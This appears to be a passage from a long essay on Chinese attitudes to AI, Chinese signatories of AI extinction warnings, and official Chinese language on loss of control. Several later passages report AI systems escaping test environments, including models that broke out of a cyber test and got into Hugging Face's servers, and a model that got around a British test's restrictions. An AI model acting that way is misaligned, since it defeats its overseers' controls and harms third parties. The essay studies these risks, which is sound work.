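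How far this protects other workers depends on politics. According to ChinaTalk, a Chinese ruling does not bind later courts as an American precedent can. Officials select some disputes as "representative cases" and have state media publicise them, so the Hangzhou case was partly a signal to employers. State media have also softened their tone since they compared opponents of driverless cars to Luddites. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had protested against Baidu's driverless taxis in 2024, but the cars still spread to other cities.

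Courts also cannot create jobs. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, expects AI to raise productivity but warns that it could severely disrupt employment. Workers have some reason to be calm about AI if they believe the government's promises, but those who remember the retraining centres may doubt them and choose to learn OpenClaw instead.

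### Experiments on culture

A third explanation, older than the growth or the lay-offs, is cultural. Many writers contrast Western stories about rebellious machines, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, with East Asian traditions that supposedly make people more comfortable with artificial beings.

In the traffic camera experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, adding AI lowered acceptance by about a point in Europe and the United States but not in China. This fits the idea of a cultural difference. Fear of falling behind is an unlikely cause, because people's opinions of traffic cameras don't affect their careers.

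*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour instead of opinions. People in Japan and the United States played games in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Some believed their partner was a human, and others believed it was an AI. Americans exploited the AI more than they exploited humans, while Japanese players treated both about the same. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reported two studies with 1,659 participants, in which people of East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than people of Western background did.

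An earlier study, published in 2007, contradicts the simple contrast between East and West. Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people from seven countries a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were not especially positive.

People can also be comfortable with a machine without expecting it to benefit society. Japanese players treated AI partners fairly, yet in the 2022 Ipsos poll Japan was much closer to the United States than to China on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks. All these studies are also limited because researchers can randomly assign who sees an AI camera but not who grows up in China. A difference between countries may therefore come from income, schooling or news coverage as easily as from ancient tradition.

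### Growth, income or culture?

Income explains much of the difference in attitudes to AI. In the KPMG study, about three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones, though Singapore is both rich and enthusiastic. Culture explains less, because Indians and Saudis are nearly as favourable as people in China without sharing their traditions, while Japan, which shares some of them, is sceptical. Hong Kong also fits a cultural explanation poorly, since its professionals were the least optimistic about AI's effect on their careers in a recruitment firm's survey of ten Asian markets, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong workers least optimistic in Asia over AI's career impact*.

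Economic growth within living memory fits the pattern best. China, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Singapore have all become much richer since the 1980s, whereas Japan has largely stagnated since the early 1990s. Growth can explain why Japan differs from South Korea and Singapore, while income and a shared East Asian culture cannot. The fit is still loose, because Saudi Arabia was almost as favourable to AI as China in 2022 although its income per person has grown slowly, and Poland was lukewarm despite decades of fast growth. Japan was also close to its Asian neighbours in the Pew Research Center's survey of 2019 and 2020.

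Poland is a difficult case for Qian too. Its state industries shed huge numbers of workers after 1989, and about a fifth of the workforce was unemployed in the early 2000s, yet fewer than half of Poles told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Lay-offs alone evidently don't make people embrace the next technology. But Qian's argument also depends on people seeing no way to resist, and Poles could vote governments out and join independent unions.

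Workers outside China also fear falling behind. In the KPMG (2025) study, 56 per cent of employees in emerging economies and 42 per cent in advanced ones were concerned about being left behind if they did not use AI at work. The Chinese share was between about half and three-fifths, which is typical of an emerging economy, while the American share was around two-fifths and the British share was 44 per cent. This fear may well raise approval in China, but a gap of perhaps 20 points at most is unlikely to account for the whole difference in attitudes.

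### Two questions that would separate hope from fear

Pollsters could test the two historical readings with a pair of questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10:

1. "Suppose nobody at work, at school or anywhere else would hold it against you if you did not use AI. How much would you want to use it?"
2. "Suppose you did not use AI for the next three years, while most people around you did. How much would your job, your income or your family's prospects suffer?"

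The first question measures how much people like AI for its own sake by asking them to assume there is no penalty for staying out. The second measures the penalty they expect. The two answers together place each respondent in one of four groups.

| | Expects to suffer little without AI | Expects to suffer a lot without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would want to use it anyway | hope | hope and fear |
| Would rather not use it | indifference or rejection | fear |

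A British poll has already shown that people can expect to use AI without liking it. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, 48 per cent said they would rather avoid AI, while 43 per cent expected to use it.

Researchers should ask both questions of people in China and the United States who say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They should vary the order, since thinking about the penalty first could make AI seem less attractive. If Qian is right, many more Chinese optimists than American ones should fall into the "fear" group. If Afra Wang's account is more accurate, most Chinese optimists should want AI even when they don't have to use it.

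A comparison within China would test the effect of the lay-offs more directly. A survey could put the same questions to people over 50 in Liaoning, where the state factories closed, and to people of similar age, education and income in Guangdong, where the new factories opened. Both groups lived under the same government and were taught the same history at school. If people learned from the lay-offs to adopt new technology out of fear, the fear group should be clearly larger in Liaoning.

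## Who in China signed the 2023 extinction statement, and why so few

Few Chinese names appear on the best-known public warning about AI, whose signatories, unlike survey respondents, are not anonymous. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a "global priority", as it should with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

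The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that its text is short because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and the organisers hoped a brief statement would open up discussion. They also wanted to create common knowledge, so that an expert who worried in private would learn how many others did. Unlike the pause letter, the statement doesn't call for any particular measure, so people who disagreed about what to do could still sign it.

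### The Chinese names on the list

When the statement came out, TechNode counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories. They were Zhang Yaqin (Ya-Qin Zhang on the English list) and Xianyuan Zhan, both of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentioned "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signatories.

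A later, longer version of the list has several hundred signatories, at least nine of whom listed a post in mainland China or with a mainland company.

| Signatory | Post given on the list |
|---|---|
| Zhang Yaqin | dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University |
| Yi Zeng | professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Xianyuan Zhan | assistant professor, Tsinghua University |
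| Jianyi Zhang | professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute |
| Hengjin Cai | professor of computer science, Wuhan University |
| Brian Tse | chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety |
| Hongwei Qin | research director, SenseTime |
| Hongyi Zhang | research scientist, ByteDance |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president of HTC |

The figure of nine is debatable. HTC is a Taiwanese electronics company, and ByteDance employs researchers outside China. Three more signatories taught at universities in Hong Kong. Counting Chinese surnames would give a much higher number, but it would include people such as Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, whose signatures are part of the American debate.

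Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement. The longer version of the list does not include the head of any Chinese AI developer, such as Baidu, Alibaba or SenseTime. The website keeps some further names behind a button, but the best-known people are near the top, so the rest are unlikely to include a famous Chinese executive. Among Western companies, Meta's leaders had not signed either, according to the press release.

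### How Chinese newspapers and scientists received it

Chinese readers had encountered the subject a few weeks earlier through the pause letter. On 12 May 2023 the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao discussed the letter at length and interviewed Yi Zeng, who had signed it. Zeng said that generative AI could turn potential risks into real ones within weeks. He thought a six-month pause was too short to prepare for them but much better than nothing, and that the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

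The other experts in the newspaper were calmer. Liang Zheng, who helps to run an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, compared intelligence to a sphere. In Liang's comparison, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had covered only a pinpoint, and large language models had covered the surface but were still far from the core. Liang was also reassured by the draft rules on generative AI that China had published in April. Zhang Weiqiang of the AI security company RealAI said that chatbots talk nonsense because of a technical defect, not self-awareness.

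The reporter concluded that the letter's signatories feared AI would take the meaning out of human life, and were not troubled by it soon surpassing human intelligence. This reading is selective, because the letter also warned of nonhuman minds that might replace people. The article repeated that warning, so Chinese readers learned of the extreme danger, but the reporter steered them towards a milder one.

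Zeng defended the extinction statement in the English edition of Global Times on 4 June. In the article, which his research centre republished as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), he insisted that neither text was meant to impede AI. He conceded that perhaps "only a minority have signed", but expected the majority to join once a minority had raised the alarm. He proposed a global AI safety committee that would include every country.

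Zeng's reasons differ from the usual Western ones. He accepted that a superintelligence might see humans as ants and compete with them for resources, but he considered present AI the more urgent danger because it is not intelligent and does not understand what a human is, or what life and death are. It could therefore threaten human survival without recognising this, and people might not notice in time. He also mentioned autonomous weapons, disinformation and the possibility that AI could inflame hostility between people. He put the long-term danger more starkly later in 2023, when he told the United Nations Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

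Zhang Yaqin was both concerned and enthusiastic about AI. On 8 June, nine days after the statement came out, he hosted a discussion of AI's risks at Tsinghua with David Krueger of the University of Cambridge and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Tsinghua AIR, *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks*, 2023). Both visitors had signed the statement, and Tegmark's institute had published the pause letter.

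On 27 June Zhang spoke at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin. He called ChatGPT the first software to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation, and said that generative AI offered a path to AGI. He welcomed the nearly 100 generative AI companies that had appeared in China within about six months. Tsinghua AIR published its account of the session under a headline calling for more confidence in entrepreneurs, researchers and companies. Someone who knew only that Zhang had signed the statement would probably take him for a pessimist, but his enthusiasm is consistent with signing it, since anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has a reason both to invest in it and to fear it.

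In these examples, the statement met with some interest and no visible hostility, but they do not show how many people in China heard of it. Global Times' English edition mainly serves foreigners, and no one appears to have systematically studied Chinese-language coverage of the statement.

### Four explanations for the short list

Signatures spread through personal contacts, and the Center for AI Safety's contacts were mostly American and British. In the longer version of the list, more than 50 signatories worked for Google DeepMind, over five times as many as in all of China. Once Hassabis had signed, DeepMind researchers could sign without worrying about their boss's reaction, but the two signatories employed by SenseTime and ByteDance had no such assurance.

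Counting signatories by their employer's country also supports this explanation. The longer version has at least eight signatories from Japan, six from South Korea and three from India. China has far more AI researchers than Japan or South Korea, so its researchers signed at a lower rate. But Indian professors risk little by signing an American statement, and India still had only a third as many signatories as China. The campaign drew few signatories from much of the world outside the English-speaking countries and Europe.

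Political caution is a plausible second cause. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. A young lecturer might well have hesitated to join a foreign campaign whose political meaning was still unclear. However, there was evidently no general ban on signing. Zeng sat on a national committee for AI governance and defended the statement in a Party-owned newspaper within a week. Jianyi Zhang's institute belongs to the General Office of the Party's Central Committee and trains officials in information security, so he would have been among the least likely to sign if the Party had told academics to stay away.

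Company heads had a more specific reason for caution. In June 2023 the rules on generative AI were still a draft, and Chinese developers were waiting for permission to offer their chatbots to the public, so it was a bad time for them to say that this kind of technology might one day lead to extinction.

Many Chinese experts also doubted that dangerous AI was near, as the comments in Wenhui Bao illustrate. Such doubt could keep people from signing, but it didn't have to, because the statement gives no date. Zeng signed although he told Wenhui Bao that current AI only *seems* intelligent. Western researchers had the same doubts. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two other pioneers of deep learning, openly opposed the pause letter.

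The last explanation is suspicion that such warnings serve to hold China back. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and seven months later the heads of the leading American laboratories warned the world about AI while continuing to build it. A Chinese researcher could easily have seen this as an attempt to stop China from catching up. Zeng's repeated assurances that the two texts would not hinder development suggest that he expected some such objection, though he never mentioned American motives. This evidence is thin, and suspicion has the least direct support of the four explanations.

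Nobody appears to have surveyed Chinese scientists about why they did not sign. The next best evidence comes from statements that Chinese scientists helped write.

### From Oxford to London

In October 2023 Zhang Yaqin and Andrew Yao convened a meeting near Oxford together with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. More than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe talked for three days, according to Tsinghua AIR, and some signed a joint statement. The meeting became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises.

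Its language was stronger than that of the extinction statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* quotes the signatories' belief that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register powerful models, require outside audits and define red lines that would trigger a system's shutdown if crossed. They also wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk*, an online forum post, quotes a press report that found these proposals more focused on existential risk than President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week.

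Chinese participation grew at the next two meetings. The counts below are based on the signatories listed by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and include the organisers' staff.

| Meeting | Signatories | With posts in China | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 | 4 | existential risk, registration and audits of models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 13 | red lines, such as a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human involvement |
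| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 12 | AI safety as a global public good, emergency plans, ways to verify safety claims |

The Beijing statement was signed by the kind of people who were missing from the May 2023 statement. They included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed both statements. The heads of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are not on any of the three lists.

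Yao's name is not on the longer version of the extinction statement, but less than five months later he helped to convene a meeting that issued a more alarming text. That autumn Yao, Zhang Yaqin and two Chinese governance scholars, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, were among the 24 people who wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which mentions the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity". Yao may have changed his mind over the summer, but it seems more likely that nobody had approached him in a way he trusted, or that he preferred a text he could help to draft. Either of these last two reasons would support the explanation based on networks and count against the idea that senior Chinese scientists found extinction far-fetched.

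The higher share of Chinese names is weaker evidence, because the organisers chose the guests. Chinese signatories rose from four to 13 when the meeting moved to Beijing, where Chinese executives can attend much more easily. Each dialogue also published its statement in both Chinese and English.

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and dealt with AI systems that deceive the people who build them. Yao signed again, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The participants stated that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for red lines that other countries could verify. The scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives in both Beijing and Shanghai. The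 organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but officials have good reason to be polite to a visiting Turing Award winner, and their enthusiasm does not commit them to act.

In April 2026 the participants met at the Royal Society in London, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports. Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed again. By then the emphasis had shifted from machines to people who misuse them. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises a warning that groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. The summary mentions loss of control as one of the wider challenges ahead. A new signature on the London text is therefore weaker evidence of a person's view of extinction than one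 on the Oxford text, because many people who think that AI will never escape human control are still afraid of hackers.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The October 2025 call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence went further than any of the dialogues. Its signatories came from well beyond AI research and agree on little else. The Asia Business Daily lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative radio host Glenn Beck alongside Yao and Zhang Yaqin. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

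Russell, another signatory, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures before anyone builds a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. On that reading, a Chinese scientist could support the call without opposing China's AI industry, since the AI Plus plan does not depend on superintelligence. Still, Yao and Zhang Yaqin were taking a more exposed position than in 2023, when they had only agreed that the risk of extinction should be treated as a priority. By signing the new text, they agreed that no laboratory, including a Chinese one, should build superintelligence for now.

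Four months later the state press covered the call sympathetically. Zeng discussed it with a commentator from People's Daily, and China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026). He predicted that a superintelligence would have its own consciousness. People might hope that it will be "super-altruistic", he said, but it could equally turn out "super-malevolent". Developers now teach AI human values by having people rate its answers. Zeng thought this method would probably fail with a superintelligence, and hoped that it could develop empathy and moral intuition by itself.

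Zeng concluded that it is better to slow down than to risk an irreversible disaster. He presented this as compatible with official policy, praising China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its emphasis on coordinating development and safety. He also said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Chinese readers could take this as a reference to the United States, which removes some of the suspicion that talk of superintelligence is an American attempt to restrain China.

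### Did a handful of signatures matter?

Singer and colleagues argue that the presence of prominent Chinese figures among the signatories of the extinction statement and at the British summit of November 2023 "legitimized" AI safety as a possible policy priority in China, though one secondary to economic growth. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents.

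The argument rests on academics being a main channel for policy ideas in China, where leaders rely on them for technical advice and foreign contacts. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Xi Jinping once sent Yao a public letter of praise. When such people sign a text beside Western Turing Award winners, an official who reads about it learns that the subject is respectable and that China has experts who can represent it abroad. A few well-connected signatories are more useful for this purpose than a thousand students. Some of the same people later built China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

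Singer and colleagues make a convincing case for the sequence of events as a whole, but a weaker one for the extinction statement itself. Neither Yao nor Xue is among its displayed signatories. The study also treats the statement together with the summit, where a Chinese vice minister spoke and China signed a declaration with the other governments present. Officials would surely have noticed the summit more than a one-sentence statement on an American website. China had paid some attention to the subject before either, since ethical norms published under the science ministry in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported this work mainly to gain a seat in international discussions.

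*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* provides good evidence against the suspicion that the scientists themselves were performing for foreigners. Most of the warnings it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to purely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad.

### What a list of names can measure

A signature is good evidence of a person's views, provided one reads what they signed. Yao has signed so many of these warnings that his concern is in little doubt. Signatures also show what Chinese scientists can say in public without apparent harm to their careers. The Oxford statement and the 2025 call show that prominent scientists had considerable freedom to speak on this subject.

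A missing signature is almost no evidence of a researcher's views, because the researcher may never have received the link, may have thought the statement absurd, or may have agreed with it but feared that signing would hurt their chances of promotion. The organisers don't publish how many people they approached in each country, so nobody can calculate what share of Chinese scientists declined.

The totals also overstate how many people were involved. People with posts in China signed the first three dialogues' statements 29 times, but only 17 individuals signed, because Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng and several others did so more than once. More than twice as many people, about 44 of the scientists with honours in Zeng and Sun's survey, saw an existential risk in strong AI, but the survey was anonymous, so they risked nothing by saying so.

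## How Chinese scientists, leaders and companies speak of loss of control

Chinese scientists were writing about machines escaping human control well before they signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. By late 2026 Xi Jinping, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had also raised the danger, so Chinese elites discuss more than AI's benefits. But when they warn of losing control they often mean something milder than extinction, they tend to blame the United States, and few of them want China to slow down.

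### Angels, devils and stronger shields

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed non-profit laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to building a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that humanity might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They traced these dangers to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that these categories resemble Western ones but that the proposed remedies are muddled. For example, Huang's paper suggests giving AGI human values through evolutionary algorithms,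 which improve programs by repeated variation and selection, but calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

Huang signed the pause letter in 2023. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. His own academy has done little research on such defences. He has long expected AGI in about 2045, which may be why he thinks there is time to build them.

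Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that an AI system's safety should improve as fast as its capability. The name refers to the 45-degree line this would produce on a graph of one against the other. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, but it has had less success in showing how to make safety keep up with capability. Zhou has called for a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1, its main model of this kind, much as companies train theirs.

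Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China in the 1970s, uses "loss of control" in a much milder sense. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody can reliably predict or steer neural networks, and he had in mind harms such as biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. Zhang is also chief scientist of the security company RealAI, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

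Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng come closest to the Western warnings. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Yao listed threats to human existence as one of three kinds of AI risk, alongside cybersecurity and social disruption. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports that Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. He added that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI.

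Other Chinese writers reject the idea that humans could lose control of AI. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the Party magazine Red Flag Manuscript, Yang Jianlei argues that AI is a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own. He attributes panic about machines replacing humans to ignorance of how the technology works. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argues in a Chinese policy journal that current models can only handle knowledge that people can write down as explicit rules, and that huge investment has barely raised productivity outside the technology sector.

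Jiang may be right about productivity, but AI systems were already overturning mathematical conjectures when he made that point, which is hard to reconcile with his account of what models can do. A weakness in Yang's argument is that a machine could resist people without being conscious, just as a chess program plays to win without wanting anything. Some of the worried scientists have invited Yang's objection by linking loss of control to machine consciousness, as Huang does in a paper and Zeng in interviews.

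### Official wording from 2021 to 2026

The idea entered government documents in small steps.

| Date | Text | What it contains on human control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from an expert committee under the science ministry | AI must always remain under human control, and people may stop a system at any time |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal | AI must always remain under human control |
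| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee | China should set up a system for supervising AI *anquan* |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | future AI might copy itself, develop self-awareness and end up "competing with humans for control" |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
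| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "operational loss of control" is a security risk |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |

The 2021 norms mention human control together with the right to refuse an AI service or stop using it, so the committee was probably thinking of ordinary users at least as much as of a superintelligence.

The Third Plenum's decision places the supervision of AI in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biological hazards. This suggests that the Central Committee meant more by *anquan* (safety or security) than control of political content, though the decision does not mention loss of control. A study guide for officials warned against sacrificing safety for growth.

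Two months later the first framework plainly described a machine takeover. It was written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also makes companies test their chatbots for political errors. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the framework could not rule out that AI would obtain outside resources by itself and seek power. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said that the 2025 principle was meant to guard against dangers to "human survival and development".

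Chinese scientists probably influenced the 2024 text. It lists self-awareness among the steps towards a struggle for control, much as Huang's paper had treated consciousness as a source of danger three years earlier. Most Western researchers leave consciousness out of their explanations of the danger. The resemblance is only weak evidence of influence, since self-aware machines also appear in many films, but it is consistent with Singer and colleagues' finding that academics are a channel for policy ideas.

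The same study describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The association connects existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and mainly represents China in discussions abroad. It has no authority over Chinese companies. Its British counterpart tests the most advanced models itself, including Chinese ones. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times.

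### Xi's speech and the break-in at Hugging Face

In a speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how humans should live with machines that begin to think, and who would ensure safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to address AI's "intrinsic" risks, which come from the technology itself, and its "derivative" risks, which come from its use.

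The demand that AI always remain under human control was five years old by then, but this was the first time China's leader had made it in public, in a speech that also used the word *shikong*. Rebecca Arcesati doubts that he meant it as Western safety researchers do, which is reasonable because the speech covers every kind of AI risk and does not describe a takeover. But once Xi has named a danger, officials and journalists can discuss it with much less risk to themselves.

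Party writers soon had an example to discuss. In July OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed the models' usual safety limits but blocked their direct access to the internet. The models broke out of the test environment, identified the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a possible source of material from the test, and got into its servers.

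On 24 July the website of *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's theoretical journal, published a commentary on the case, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). Zhong compares the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers, and describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses up the whole Earth. In both examples the AI bears no malice and is only removing obstacles to its task. Zhong also points out that a system can produce only safe sentences and still do something dangerous through hundreds of small steps.

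This is close to the standard Western argument and does not depend on AI being conscious. Zhong quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, also presents Yann LeCun's objections, and sides with the growing number of people who consider the danger real.

His conclusions are more conventional. He writes that refusing AI can never be the answer. He criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation, and the United States for leaving safety to the market, citing the break-in as proof. A Chinese reader would conclude from his account that loss of control is a serious danger and that American policy is responsible for it.

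### Why Beijing and Trump both distrust a slowdown

American laboratories stepped up their warnings in September, and the Chinese government responded mostly defensively. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a government outlet that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security nationwide, The Straits Times reports.

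Chen's fear differs from Zeng's because a model that obeyed its American owners perfectly could still attack a Chinese power grid. Its obedience would make it more useful to them. Solving loss of control would not reassure a minister who worries about such an attack.

Global Times had reported the Anthropic researchers' warning of human extinction, but the newspaper attacked the company's call for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic and suspected a plan to hold China back. Donald Trump, by contrast, said that those who wanted to slow AI down were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A slowdown could help either country, depending on who has to stop and whether export controls on chips stay in place, but each side assumed the terms that would be worst for itself.

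Dismissing American motives is consistent with the official texts on loss of control, since someone can believe both that AI may escape human control and that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to protect its lead. Locating the danger in America is also convenient, because a Chinese writer can then describe it vividly without criticising the AI Plus plan or any Chinese company.

### One sentence in *Qiushi*

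The strongest official wording on loss of control so far appeared on 16 November 2026, in the printed edition of *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) is about the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide. Most of it repeats familiar complaints that a few rich countries own most large models, that international negotiations take years, and that unnamed countries use export controls to split the industry.

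The article lists several risks that cross borders, including forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and electricity, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Near the end of the same paragraph, an unusual sentence describes what the article calls an even more alarming risk. It says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations, which might even lead to major risks "threatening human survival".

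Qing Yuan's phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), is ambiguous. Chinese writers who mean AI that improves itself faster and faster generally use 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), with the ordinary word for an explosion. *Baofa* can also mean a burst or outbreak, as of a volcano or an epidemic, and jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, mentions Chinese readers who prefer this looser sense. The context favours the stronger sense of self-improving AI, because earlier in the article Qing Yuan describes advanced AI agents as continually evolving by themselves, beyond what traditional methods of assessment can predict.

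Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, regards this as the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. There are good reasons to see it as a signal of policy, since the Central Committee publishes *Qiushi* and its editors would print a claim about the end of humanity only deliberately. Eleven days after the printed article, the journal's website repeated the sentence word for word in a shorter article for a wider readership, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The timing of the printed article may also have been deliberate, since Xi was to meet Trump three days later.

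There are equally good reasons to see it as the journal's own view. Qing Yuan's byline gives no post or institution. The article quotes Xi several times, but does not attribute this sentence to him. Five months earlier, in *Qiushi*'s sister magazine, *Red Flag Manuscript*, Yang had dismissed fears of machines replacing humans, so the Party's theorists had evidently not agreed on a line.

The proposed remedies are also much weaker than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also room for companies to experiment. Qing Yuan suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That is sensible advice for rivals who distrust each other, but a slow way to deal with models that are already escaping their constraints. Qing Yuan does not call for slower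 AI development.

The second reading fits better for now. The article shows, without committing the government to anything, that a threat to human survival has become a respectable subject in the Party's most authoritative journal. The case that policy had changed would be much stronger if Xi repeated the phrase or a regulator restricted AI that improves itself. On 1 December the theory page of People's Daily returned to more familiar language, quoting Xi's July demand for "safe and controllable" AI and calling this an important condition for high-quality development.

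### What the companies want to build

Kyle Chan's description of China as "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled" fit the official emphasis on applications. It also fit Huawei, whose founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in late 2025 that Americans were pursuing AGI and superintelligence while China was more interested in practical uses. The description has since become less accurate, at least for companies that develop leading models.

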